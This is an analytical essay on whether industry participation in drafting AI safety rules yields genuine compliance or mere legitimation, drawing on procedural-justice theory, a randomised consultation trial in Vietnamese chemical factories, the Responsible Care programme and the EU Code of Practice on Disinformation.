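# Industry participation in writing AI safety rules: does it produce compliance in China and in Western democracies?

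## What industry participation is, and how to tell internalised norms from legitimation

Industry participation means that firms, including their engineers, comment on, draft or negotiate the rules that will later bind them. American environmental regulators have worked this way for decades, and governments in China, the European Union and the United States now do the same with AI safety rules. Supporters expect people who helped write a rule to understand it, think it fair and follow it. Critics expect participation to make the rule look well founded and the company look responsible without changing how the engineers work.

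Internalisation means that a firm follows a safety norm because it accepts the norm, and so keeps following it when nobody checks and when compliance becomes more expensive. Legitimation means that participation raises the standing of a rule, a regulator or a firm without changing what the firm does. The two look similar from outside because both involve cooperative firms and signed documents.

Regulators take this risk because firms hold most of the technical knowledge. Regulators lack information on costs, quality and much else about how firms operate, a point that Malesky and Taussig's *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies* traces to the economist George Stigler in 1971. They depend on firms even more in AI, because developers run the systems and control much of the data and computing power needed to study them.

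It is less clear how much of that knowledge firms share in public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the sources cited in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 American federal dockets about AI (a docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information). At equal length, business comments contained less evidence than the others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Counting citations would miss uncited knowledge, such as an engineer's account of how a model fails in testing. Still, the result casts some doubt on the usual justification for asking firms first.

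### The forms it takes

Forms of participation differ in how much of its own obligations a firm gets to write, and public comment lets it write the least. Under the American Administrative Procedure Act, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone and must consider them, but it may reject them all. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments, often from well-resourced groups, to build a record that will stand up in court. An acknowledgement is therefore poor evidence that a comment influenced the rule. Yackee and colleagues, however, find that agencies do respond to comments, and disproportionately to those from businesses.

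In closed consultation, officials choose whom to ask and talk to them in private. Outsiders cannot compare what a firm requested with what it got, and invitations tend to go to firms with connections. Malesky and Taussig describe ordinary business influence in Vietnam as back-room access for large, politically connected companies.

A seat on a standards committee gives a firm a more direct role in drafting. A law may require "adequate" testing and leave the committee to decide which tests to run, how often, and what records to keep. Chinese firms do this work on TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which also writes AI safety standards. In Europe the equivalent bodies are CEN and CENELEC. These committees can decide much of what a rule requires in practice, and few people outside the industry have the time or expertise to follow their work.

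Firms can also draft a whole code or rule together with officials and other interested parties. The American version is regulatory negotiation, which the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 formalised. A chartered committee of firms, public interest groups and the agency seeks consensus on a draft, which the agency then puts out for ordinary public comment. A more recent, related example is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models (the GPAI Code), published in July 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that industry participation significantly shaped the Code, and that both the Code and the EU's standards for high-risk AI leave providers considerable discretion over how to comply.

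Voluntary commitments are at the far end, where firms have the most say over their own duties. They are public pledges that carry no legal penalty of their own. A firm decides whether to take on any obligation, and often helps write it. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI systems after training, ranks self-regulation as the weakest of its four scenarios because such pledges formalise what willing firms already do and set "a floor that binds only the signatories".

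These forms occur within two broader arrangements, co-regulation and consultative policymaking. In co-regulation, industry helps to write detailed rules under a law, and a public authority approves or enforces them. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* recounts how European officials long thought codes of practice too weak for this purpose but came to accept them over the past decade. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can take a firm's commitments under a code into account when setting a fine. In consultative policymaking, a one-party state seeks comments and expertise on draft rules but keeps the final decision. Political scientists, including Truex, and Balla and Liao, argue that consultation helps authoritarian governments to last. A government may therefore get what it wanted from a consultation even if no firm changes its conduct.

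### Why taking part might raise compliance

The simplest reason participation could increase compliance is that it improves the rule. Firms know which requirements are impossible in practice and which ones miss the danger, and a regulator who hears this can write rules that firms are able to follow. Ayres and Braithwaite made the classic case for such exchange in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). But a better rule helps every firm, whether or not it took part, so comparing participants with non-participants will not reveal this benefit.

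Taking part also teaches firms what a rule requires. An OECD (1993) paper on regulatory compliance lists "failure of understanding" first among the reasons people break rules. A firm that has worked through a draft understands the rule, and it may also conclude that the government means to enforce it. A regulator could get the same effect without consultation by sending every firm a clear leaflet, so a good study needs one group that receives the information and another that receives it and is also asked for an opinion.

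The most ambitious explanation is procedural justice, the theory that people judge an authority largely by how fairly it treats them and are more likely to obey it when they think it fair. Thibaut and Walker (1975) began this line of research by distinguishing control over a procedure (the chance to present one's case) from control over the decision. Leventhal (1980) added to the criteria for a fair process, and Tyler (1990), in *Why People Obey the Law*, connected fairness to obedience. He argued that people obey the law less because they fear punishment than because they think the authorities are legitimate, meaning entitled to decide. Later researchers usually list six elements of a fair process: a voice in it, consistency, impartiality, accuracy, a way to correct mistakes, and respectful treatment.

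According to procedural justice theory, when a firm has a say in the rules, its managers come to see the regulator as competent and fair. They then feel some obligation to follow the regulator's decisions, and the firm complies even when it is unlikely to be caught. This last step distinguishes the theory from the other explanations, because only procedural justice predicts internalisation. A firm can follow a well-designed rule because compliance is cheap, or a well-understood rule because it fears a fine, without accepting the norm behind either.

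Most of the evidence that fair procedures improve compliance concerns individuals, such as Chicago residents and drunk drivers in Australia. Companies differ from individuals, and the evidence on them is thinner. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 341 Australian nursing homes that government teams had inspected twice, mostly 18 to 20 months apart, against 31 standards of care. They asked the homes' directors how fair the process had been and looked for improvement between the inspections. Of the aspects of fairness they measured, only the director's sense of having had some control over the process was associated with better compliance. This is encouraging for industry participation, because participation gives companies some control. But the directors were describing influence over inspectors' ratings, and they had not written the standards.

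Rorie, Simpson and colleagues, in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, surveyed business professionals about breaking environmental law, using hypothetical situations. Fairness and legitimacy made a difference only where managers had direct contact with regulators. If that carries over to AI, a safety engineer who spends a year on a standards committee may come to believe in the standard, but the executive who sets the release date may not if they have never met anyone from the regulator.

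Malesky and Taussig's *The danger of not listening to firms* (2017) found that in Vietnam, participation improved compliance only when firms thought the government was responsive to their input. Participating firms that thought it was unresponsive complied less than firms that had not taken part.

### How it can fail

Participation can weaken the rule. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes Stigler's 1971 statement of regulatory capture, which was that industry generally acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article lists rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the firms, and resources in few hands as conditions that make a sector prone to capture. AI meets all of these conditions. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues treat industry participation as both an important part of policymaking and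 a possible cause of capture, which seems the right starting point.

Showing that capture has happened is harder than showing that firms tried. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined news coverage around major AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate influence, many of them familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News stories are good evidence of these attempts, but weaker evidence of whether a given clause would otherwise have been stricter. Carpenter, whom Tran and colleagues cite on this point, warns that a rule can match an industry's wishes without capture having occurred.

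Capture also makes the compliance rate a poor measure of success unless we know how the rule changed. Suppose a draft requires a safety test before every release, and firms persuade the regulator to accept one test a year. Compliance will probably go up, but the number of tests will not. Malesky and Taussig call this the "weaker law" version of the link between participation and compliance.

In symbolic compliance, the rule may stay strict on paper, but firms respond with documents, committees or statements that satisfy its form without changing their practice. The founding work is a 1992 article by the sociologist Lauren Edelman on American civil rights law. *Organizations and Law*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, explains that the law banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. *Working Law* (Edelman,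 2016) shows that judges came to accept an employer's policies and procedures as signs that it obeyed the law, so the regulated organisations had in effect supplied the law's meaning. Much AI safety regulation also relies on loosely defined terms. Words such as "appropriate" and "state of the art" leave firms to decide what the rules require, and firms that help to write the guidance shape that meaning both when they draft it and when they comply.

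Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, explains why a firm might pay for a compliance programme that is only symbolic. American law reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme. Courts can see that a programme exists but can hardly tell whether it works, especially after the event, so a firm that profits from misconduct can copy the outward signs of an effective programme and still reduce its liability. Krawiec adds that honest firms must pay for the same kind of programme, because not having one would count against them.

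A firm may also gain only reputation from taking part. It need not even build a programme, because joining the discussions or signing alongside a head of government may be enough to reassure customers and legislators. Krawiec calls this gain "market legitimacy". Firms can also have more calculated motives. Rorie and colleagues review research in which firms exceed environmental rules to show good faith before a future violation, or to encourage stricter rules that will strain their competitors. In the last case conduct improves, but for reasons that have little to do with accepting a norm.

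### When legitimacy is itself a cause

Evidence of legitimation does not count against internalisation, because a company can do both. It can sincerely adopt a code's testing requirements while taking credit for a transparency chapter that it ignores. Its engineers may also accept a norm that its sales department regards as advertising.

Legitimation and internalisation also overlap at a deeper level. Legitimacy, in Tyler's sense, is a belief that an authority is entitled to decide, and if Tyler is right, that belief makes people comply. If firms come to see a regulator as more legitimate, they could be starting to internalise its norms, or the change could go no further, and researchers cannot tell which from opinion surveys.

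*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000), the best-known study of regulatory negotiation, shows how hard it is to tell internalised norms from legitimation. It draws on interviews and data from people who had worked on US Environmental Protection Agency rules. Those who had negotiated their rule reported more learning, a better rule and more satisfaction than those who had gone through ordinary rulemaking. They also found the result more acceptable, which is the "legitimacy benefit" of the title. Self-interest explained only part of this, since satisfaction stayed higher after the researchers allowed for how much each participant's organisation gained. Participants named the agency and big business as the most influential parties under both procedures, so negotiation did not seem to make capture worse, although smaller groups struggled with the expense.

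The study did not measure whether these firms then obeyed the rules more often. Early supporters of negotiation had expected higher compliance because they thought firms would be more likely to follow rules they had agreed to, but this remained an expectation.

### Four tests

A compliance outcome is a measured fact about what a firm did after a rule or pledge, as opposed to what it said. Such outcomes could settle whether the firm has internalised a norm or is using it for legitimation. The four tests are whether the firm's conduct changed relative to a comparison group, whether it complies where nobody checks, whether it keeps complying when costs rise, and how much staff, money and authority it gives to safety.

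Participants may comply more because firms already inclined to comply choose to take part, and the comparison group is meant to address this selection effect. The numbers below are invented and show the share of audited safety requirements that two groups of firms meet before and after some of them help write a code.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80% | 85% | +5 points |
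| Non-participants | 40% | 50% | +10 points |

These figures give no evidence that participation improved compliance. Participants now comply at 85% and other firms at 50%, but the gap of 35 points was 40 points before anyone took part, so participants gained 5 points less than the firms that stayed away. A press release that reported only the current rates would make participation look effective.

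Even that reading assumes that both groups would have improved by the same number of points without the code, and firms that start at 80% have less room to rise. Participants removed a quarter of their initial failures (5 of 20 points) and non-participants a sixth (10 of 60), so by that measure the participants look better. The example shows that the raw gap is worthless as evidence, but it can't show that participation did harm.

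Participants pass this test if they improve more than firms that began in a similar position, on a measure that stays the same when the rule changes. They fail it if they were already ahead by the same amount before taking part. The cleanest way to rule out an earlier lead is to choose participants at random. Malesky and Taussig did this in Vietnam, and firms invited to comment on a draft rule later complied somewhat more than those not invited.

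*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) tested in the laboratory whether having a say in a rule changes behaviour. Volunteers played a game in which cheating a cooperative partner earned 60 points and cooperating earned 50, then voted on a fine that would cut the cheat's reward to 48. A computer sometimes overrode the vote at random. The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether the group or the computer had chosen it. The fine's effect on cooperation was 40 percent larger when the group had chosen it, which suggests that having a say can change behaviour and that selection does not account for the difference. A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the result with a new method but found no such effect in a task where nobody's pay depended on anyone else's effort. Which of the two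 tasks AI safety resembles is unclear, because competing developers depend on each other's restraint but writing an honest risk report is mostly solitary work.

One test of internalisation is whether a firm behaves the same way when nobody checks. Volkswagen is the standard example of failure. In 2015 it emerged that the company had installed software that let some diesel cars pass emissions tests while they emitted up to forty times the permitted amount on the road. Good results under inspection are weak evidence of internalisation, because the expectation of being caught can also produce them. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991) found some link between firms' compliance and the likelihood of detection, but none with the severity of the penalty. A firm passes the test if surprise visits, leaks, court records or former employees show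 the same practice that inspectors see, though this evidence will nearly always be indirect and late.

Persistence is easier to observe, but observers have to wait until keeping a promise conflicts with the firm's commercial interests, such as when a rival is about to release a better model or a promised test would delay a launch. A firm meets this criterion if it runs the test anyway, but not if it drops or narrows the promise just as it starts to constrain the firm. There are honest reasons to revise a safety rule, such as finding that a test measured the wrong thing, so it matters whether the firm gave its reasons in advance and replaced the rule with something equally demanding.

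The resources a firm commits to safety show what it was willing to give up. A firm passes this test if the people responsible for safety have a budget, access to the systems and the authority to stop a release, and have used that authority at least once. A committee whose advice has never changed a decision fails, however distinguished its members. Money alone is a weak sign, because the ineffective compliance programmes Krawiec describes were often expensive. Authority is harder to fake, at least once there is a case on record in which safety staff objected and the firm delayed the product.

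## A field experiment in Vietnam on consulting firms about a chemical safety rule

The best evidence on whether consultation makes firms comply comes from Vietnamese factories that handle dangerous chemicals. The political scientist Edmund Malesky and the management scholar Markus Taussig ran a randomised trial there between 2014 and 2016 and published it in the *American Political Science Review* in 2019. They randomly chose which firms to ask for comments on a draft safety rule, and about a year later they sent auditors to inspect the factories. Random selection matters because firms that volunteer for consultation may already be more likely to comply. Vietnam is also a one-party state, so the trial is more relevant to China than most research on regulation.

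### The rule and the firms

*How Do Firms Feel About Participation by Their Peers* (Malesky and Taussig 2019) describes how Vietnam's Ministry of Labour, Invalids and Social Affairs drafted a rule to protect workers from hazardous chemicals. The bureau in charge had seven full-time employees and three interns, and its drafting committee did not include a chemist. The committee downloaded other countries' regulations, visited one large state-owned company and one foreign multinational, and copied most of the state-owned company's internal safety standards into the draft. That company used only chemicals whose fires water can put out, so the draft allowed only water-based extinguishers. A factory with other chemicals would have broken the law by keeping the right extinguishers. The committee corrected the mistake after several firms complained, which is a clear example of why regulators should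 consult industry.

Since 2008 Vietnamese law had required ministries to post their drafts for 60 days of public comment, but many ignored it. Ministries posted 256 of 662 legal documents, according to Malesky and Taussig's appendix. The researchers therefore worked through the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry (VCCI), a business association that gets part of its budget from the central government and whose top leaders are Communist Party members.

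The experiment began with a tax-office list of 18,701 firms in Hanoi and ten nearby provinces. Most were defunct, could not be reached or did not use chemicals. Of the 2,635 that remained, 1,200 agreed to take part, and most of these were small.

Interviewers visited all the firms between October 2014 and January 2015 and met the chief executive at 64% of them. The 388 placebo firms watched a seven-minute video about VCCI's general efforts to collect business opinion, which gave them no special notice of the chemical rule. The 295 informed firms received the draft, a blue sheet summarising its 11 most demanding clauses, and a video explaining those clauses. The 517 consulted firms received the same materials and then answered questions on a tablet about what each clause would cost, how good it was and whether it needed improving. In April 2015 they also received a report by post on how the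 committee had revised the draft.

The auditors visited about 13 months after the first visits, between November 2015 and March 2016. VCCI presented the audit as a free advice service and promised not to pass the findings to regulators. The auditors had long experience of chemical safety in Vietnamese factories, and the researchers did not tell them the study's purpose or design. The ministry had dropped one of the 11 clauses by then, so the auditors used the remaining ten and rated each firm from 1 to 5 on every clause that applied to it. The researchers counted a 3 or better as compliance and calculated the share of relevant clauses that each firm met. The rule was so badly written that the ratings depended on the auditors' judgement, even for things like washbasins and fuses.

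By this stage about 30% of each group had closed, moved, changed business or refused a second visit, which left 830 firms.

### What the auditors found

| | Placebo firms | Informed firms | Consulted firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the draft rule | 20% | 45% | 58% |
| Let the auditors into the factory | 60% | 58% | 66% |
| Average share of clauses met, counting refusals as zero | 36% | 35% | 40% |

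To measure views of the government's authority, interviewers asked managers at both visits whether officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them. The wording had to be mild because managers would not have answered honestly if they thought the question was about Party rule. Agreement rose from 49.8% to 73.4% among consulted firms. It rose from 52.4% to 69.2% in the other two groups combined, possibly because every firm had received friendly visits from VCCI. Consultation thus added 6.8 percentage points. This effect is statistically significant at the usual 5% level in the main analysis, but narrowly misses that level in a simpler version in the appendix. It also comes from a single survey question, and Malesky and Taussig give more weight to what firms did.

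The most reliable behavioural result is that consulted firms were more willing to admit the auditors. The published estimate, a gain of 9.3 points, compares consulted firms with informed firms because of how the researchers coded the groups. Malesky and Taussig describe it as a gain over placebo firms, and so does J-PAL's *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, a summary by the research network that helped to fund the trial. The appendix puts the gain over placebo firms at 7.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 14. The researchers also did not include access among the compliance outcomes they registered in advance, so this result deserves a little less trust than one from a planned measure.

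The published gain in compliance inside the factory is 5.5 points (about 1 to 10), again measured against informed firms. Measured against placebo firms, the gain is 3.8 points (just above zero to about 7), and it is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for differences in how strict auditors are.

A bigger difficulty is that auditors could not score factories they never entered, and 38% of the firms refused them entry. The researchers scored every refusal as zero compliance, on the reasonable suspicion that these firms had something to hide. A group's compliance score therefore rises whenever more of its firms let auditors in, even if no factory is any safer. Dividing each group's average score by its rate of access gives the average among factories that auditors actually saw, which is about 60% for placebo, informed and consulted firms alike. Nearly all of the measured gain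 in compliance thus reflects the gain in access and is not a separate effect.

Consultation may still have improved compliance despite the equal scores. If it persuaded some of the worse factories to let auditors in, those factories would have lowered their group's average, and an equal score would mean that the others had improved. Malesky and Taussig tested how much their result depends on compliance in the factories auditors didn't see. The result stays significant as long as those factories met no more than 32% of the clauses on average, and the effect disappears at about 60%. They also found that in districts where auditors got into more than 80% of factories, consulted firms scored about 6 points higher than informed firms, but with only 207 firms the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

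In the appendix's breakdown by clause, consulted firms scored higher than informed firms on all ten clauses, though several of the gaps were close to zero. The largest gains, of about 11 points each, were for protecting storehouses from lightning and for providing somewhere to wash off splashed chemicals. With ten clauses, one or two could easily look significant by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter test as the number of comparisons grows. Only lightning protection and washing facilities remained significant at the 5% level. Explosion-proof lighting narrowly missed it, at 6%. The ministry had loosened the wording of both significant clauses (for instance, a tap would now do instead of a basin), but the change applied to every firm, so it cannot explain why consulted firms did better.

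### Legitimacy or something else

Malesky and Taussig attribute the consulted firms' greater compliance to legitimacy because information alone had no detectable effect. Informed firms received the same draft, summary and video as consulted firms, but they admitted auditors and met the rule's clauses at slightly lower rates than placebo firms, a difference well within chance. The consulted firms had also received the April report, so the extra contact might have explained their greater compliance. To test this, the researchers sent the report to 97 randomly chosen informed firms. It made no detectable difference, and consulted firms still scored 6.8 points higher than informed firms that had received the report.

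Consulted firms also do not seem to have complied more because they had won an easier rule. Only 28% of them offered a comment clear and substantial enough to be useful to the ministry. When the researchers excluded these firms, along with similar ones from the other groups, the estimated effect of consultation went up. According to the appendix, firms' comments led directly to changes in just three clauses, while officials and other government experts prompted the rest of the changes. One firm suggested allowing welding closer to a chemical store than the draft's 20 metres if there was a wall in between. The ministry cut the distance to 15 metres but did not require a wall.

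Most consulted firms were responding to a rule they had done nothing to change. This fits the theory of procedural justice, and it suits governments that want cooperation without making concessions. Although most consulted firms had not provided a usable comment, 91% agreed at the second visit that providing comments had improved their opinion of the rule's quality.

I would not go as far as the researchers do on legitimacy, however. -

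## Earlier industry codes in democracies: chemical safety and online disinformation

The factories in Vietnam commented on a rule that officials had already drafted, but American and European firms have written their own codes of conduct. There is enough evidence to judge two of these codes. The American chemical industry has run Responsible Care, a programme on pollution and plant safety, since 1989, and large internet platforms have belonged to an EU code on disinformation since 2018. The evidence on chemicals is much better, because American law requires factories to disclose their toxic emissions whether or not they belong to Responsible Care.

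### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every American chemical company. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except near chemical plants, the public did not distinguish between companies, so careful firms shared the blame for careless ones. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it.

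The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to have certain procedures and employ certain specialists, but set no limit on emissions. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each firm decide how much to reduce and how. King and Lenox point out that a scheme to save paper in the office could have qualified. Each year, every company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to check the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox wrote.

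King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other firms. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American factories have had to report since 1987, and followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms up to 1996. In 1990, 130 of these firms were members, and they owned about a third of the plants. The inventory covers both phosgene, which has been used as a chemical weapon, and food colouring, so adding up pounds would have meant little. King and Lenox instead weighted each chemical by the inverse of the quantity at which firms must report a spill. That quantity is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of the alcohol. They then scored each plant on the gap between its actual emissions and their estimate of what a plant of its size and line of business would normally emit.

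The firms that joined were dirtier, larger and better known than their competitors. This reverses the usual selection effect, in which the firms most inclined to comply sign up. A firm with a bad record has more to gain from the association's good name. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance, since a member that had an accident could say it had followed the industry's accepted practice.

In King and Lenox's main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. Members could still have published flattering figures, because the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began, and found that non-members had started improving faster while members had continued at the same rate. The programme may have helped mainly by directing critics' attention to the firms outside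 it.

A stricter method weakened this result. When each firm was compared with its own earlier record, which removes any lasting difference between members and other firms, membership had no significant effect. But this comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other firms did, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that membership slowed firms' progress, though they are more confident that it did not speed it up.

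Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) dealt with selection more directly. It followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant in question. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may make the company more willing to join Responsible Care, but it gives Dow no direct reason to clean up a plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's emissions change, membership is a plausible cause. Another instrument was whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, since such a firm cannot have joined the association for the programme's sake.

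One study found that plants whose owners took part in the chemical industry's safety code released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference was equal to roughly four years of reductions.

That figure is less certain than it looks. The earlier version, with a somewhat smaller sample, found no average change in pollution relative to a plant's size in most of its calculations, and a 7–9% increase in toxic air pollution in several others. The Dow reasoning is also open to question, because a company under pressure in New Jersey might move its dirtiest work to Louisiana, which would look like extra pollution caused by membership. Still, neither version found that members cleaned up faster on average, nor did King and Lenox.

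Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also cite Givel, who used formerly confidential trade association documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to hold off regulation. Documents about motive cannot establish what happened at the plants, but these are consistent with the emissions data, so Responsible Care looks like legitimation as far as pollution is concerned.

### Accidents and outside auditors

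The programme did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 chemical plants over the same years and found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Their slides on the research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, describe these as work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

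The size of this benefit depends heavily on the method. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gives an estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate. The larger estimate relies on the assumption that pressure over pollution affects a firm's accidents only by making it join. This may not hold, because a plant that replaces old equipment to satisfy a pollution inspector may also become safer. The matched comparison does not need this assumption, but it cannot account for unrecorded differences between firms. Even the smaller reduction would avoid $180 million in losses a year, so it would be wrong to dismiss Responsible Care as empty.

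The most likely reason the same code reduced accidents but not pollution is that an explosion injures a firm's own workers, stops its production and gets into the news, while routine emissions do the firm little harm. A manager who learned about a safer valve at an association workshop already had good reason to install it. If so, Responsible Care was useful for spreading knowledge, but the drop in accidents would not show that members had accepted a norm they previously rejected.

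After years of criticism the association overhauled the programme in 2002. Its vice-president, Yosie, told the student newspaper Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new security programme would include outside verification. From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an outside auditor. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care to "achieve its promise".

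Later studies found little sign that compulsory third-party certification reduced emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after certification became compulsory. It covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents.

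Neither result rules out a small improvement, and the accident study tested only whether certification added anything to a programme that may already have been reducing accidents. But supporters of outside auditing could reasonably have hoped for a larger improvement. One explanation is that the auditors were checking the wrong thing, the management system. A factory can have an excellent system, with all its paperwork in order, and still emit as much as before. Krawiec's criticism of compliance programmes applies here too.

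### The EU code on disinformation

Nobody keeps an inventory of disinformation like the one for toxic emissions. The platforms hold most of the relevant data, so outsiders have mainly had to assess what the companies report about themselves.

Platforms and advertising associations wrote the first Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018, at the European Commission's initiative. In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) say this was the first time platforms had agreed on standards for regulating themselves. Reviewers, including the Commission, soon complained that the code's promises were vague, that it had no measurable targets and that nobody independently verified platforms' claims. The signatories produced a stronger version in 2022, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures. It covers advertising, fake accounts, help for users, and cooperation with researchers and fact-checkers,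 but each signatory chooses which commitments to accept.

Signatories must answer set questions about each measure and often supply figures, some of them by country. For example, a platform that commits to giving approved researchers access to data through an independent body must disclose how much it has paid towards that body and how many research projects have received data. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU report every six months.

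Mündges and Park led a team that graded the first reports under the new version, which five companies published in early 2023 and which totaled 859 pages. At least two people coded each section, and the possible scores were 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) and 3 (good). In *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Botan and Meyer (2025) later assessed four of the companies on eight commitments for the first half of 2024. They did this work for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, and checked the platforms' claims against outside sources where they could.

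| Company | Average score, early 2023 | Measures with missing or unsuitable figures, early 2023 | Ratings on eight commitments, first half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.1 | 53% | 2 high, 4 partial, 2 low |
| Meta | 2.0 | 65% | 6 partial, 2 low |
| Microsoft | 1.9 | 59% | 8 low |
| TikTok | 2.0 | 50% | 2 high, 6 partial |
| Twitter | 1.0 | 100% | had left the code |

The two reviews used different scales and covered different parts of the code, so the table cannot show whether compliance rose or fell. It does show companies failing to describe what they were doing, which was their easiest commitment. Some answers had little to do with the question. When asked about tools to improve users' media literacy, Instagram described a campaign that taught young people to check their privacy settings and manage their screen time. Meta wrote of its fact-checking labels that "we know this program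 is working", but offered little evidence.

Reporting quality is not a reliable measure of conduct, so Botan and Meyer also surveyed 91 experts in 25 countries about how well the platforms' efforts worked. The results are hard to interpret. The written summary calls the efforts very limited and often symbolic, but the ratings put Meta's support for researchers at "excellent" and Google's work at "good" in all three areas. The ratings may reflect which companies the respondents had worked with more than they reflect the spread of false stories.

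Platforms showed some signs of real change. Google tested its information panels on users and helped to fund fact-checkers. Agence Europe's *European elections avoided pitfall of massive online disinformation according to EDPB report* cites several sources who said that platforms such as Meta improved their moderation and reporting policies immediately after signing the code. But the platforms were also expecting the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, and no study has a comparison group that could separate the code's effect from the law's.

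Twitter's case is clearer. The company signed the 2022 code before Elon Musk bought it that October. Many sections of its first report were empty, and others seemed to be copied from its website. In May 2023 it withdrew from the code. The new owner did not keep the commitments that earlier managers had made, and the code had no penalty for leaving.

### What happened when the code gained legal force

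The code became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act on 1 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), the signatories had asked for this. Joining remains voluntary, but independent auditors now check each year whether large platforms keep the commitments they have accepted, and the Commission uses the code as a benchmark for judging whether a platform has done enough to reduce serious risks. The EU also chose this arrangement, known as co-regulation, for its GPAI Code.

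Several platforms reduced their commitments as the change approached. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), a report by a network of European fact-checkers, records that Google Search, YouTube and LinkedIn dropped the section on cooperation with fact-checkers. LinkedIn argued that the section was out of proportion to the risks on its service. TikTok kept its commitment but made it conditional on other platforms signing up. Meta's fact-checking programme in Europe remained among the best, though the company had announced that it would end its American programme.

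Fact-checkers have an interest here, because some of them work for the platforms. But anyone can check which commitments a company has dropped. Besides dropping commitments, Google announced in June 2025 that it would remove fact-checking snippets from its search results. *Report September 2025* (2025), which fact-checkers filed under the code, cites Google's own figures showing that these snippets had displayed fact-checks more than 120 million times every six months in the EU.

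These withdrawals suggest that the platforms had not internalised the commitments they dropped, especially since they withdrew just as auditors and regulators were about to start holding them to those commitments. They may have had other reasons, including LinkedIn's argument that it posed little risk and the political mood in the United States. The withdrawals also make future compliance rates harder to interpret, because a platform can improve its rate by promising less.

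The first reports since the change came out in March 2026 and covered the second half of 2025. The Commission's announcement describes their contents, including chapters on elections and the war in Ukraine, but does not evaluate them. Other evidence about the platforms' conduct is discouraging. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) found systemic failures in how platforms enforced their rules on political advertising and coordinated fake activity during Hungary's election in April 2026. In August the EU told Meta and TikTok to strengthen their monitoring and fact-checking, according to The Jakarta Post's *EU tells Meta, TikTok to boost monitoring, fact-checking* (2026). A social media rumour that the border at Ceuta was open had apparently helped set off a deadly rush into the Spanish territory. This evidence concerns problems that the code is meant to reduce, but it is not a formal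 assessment of the code.

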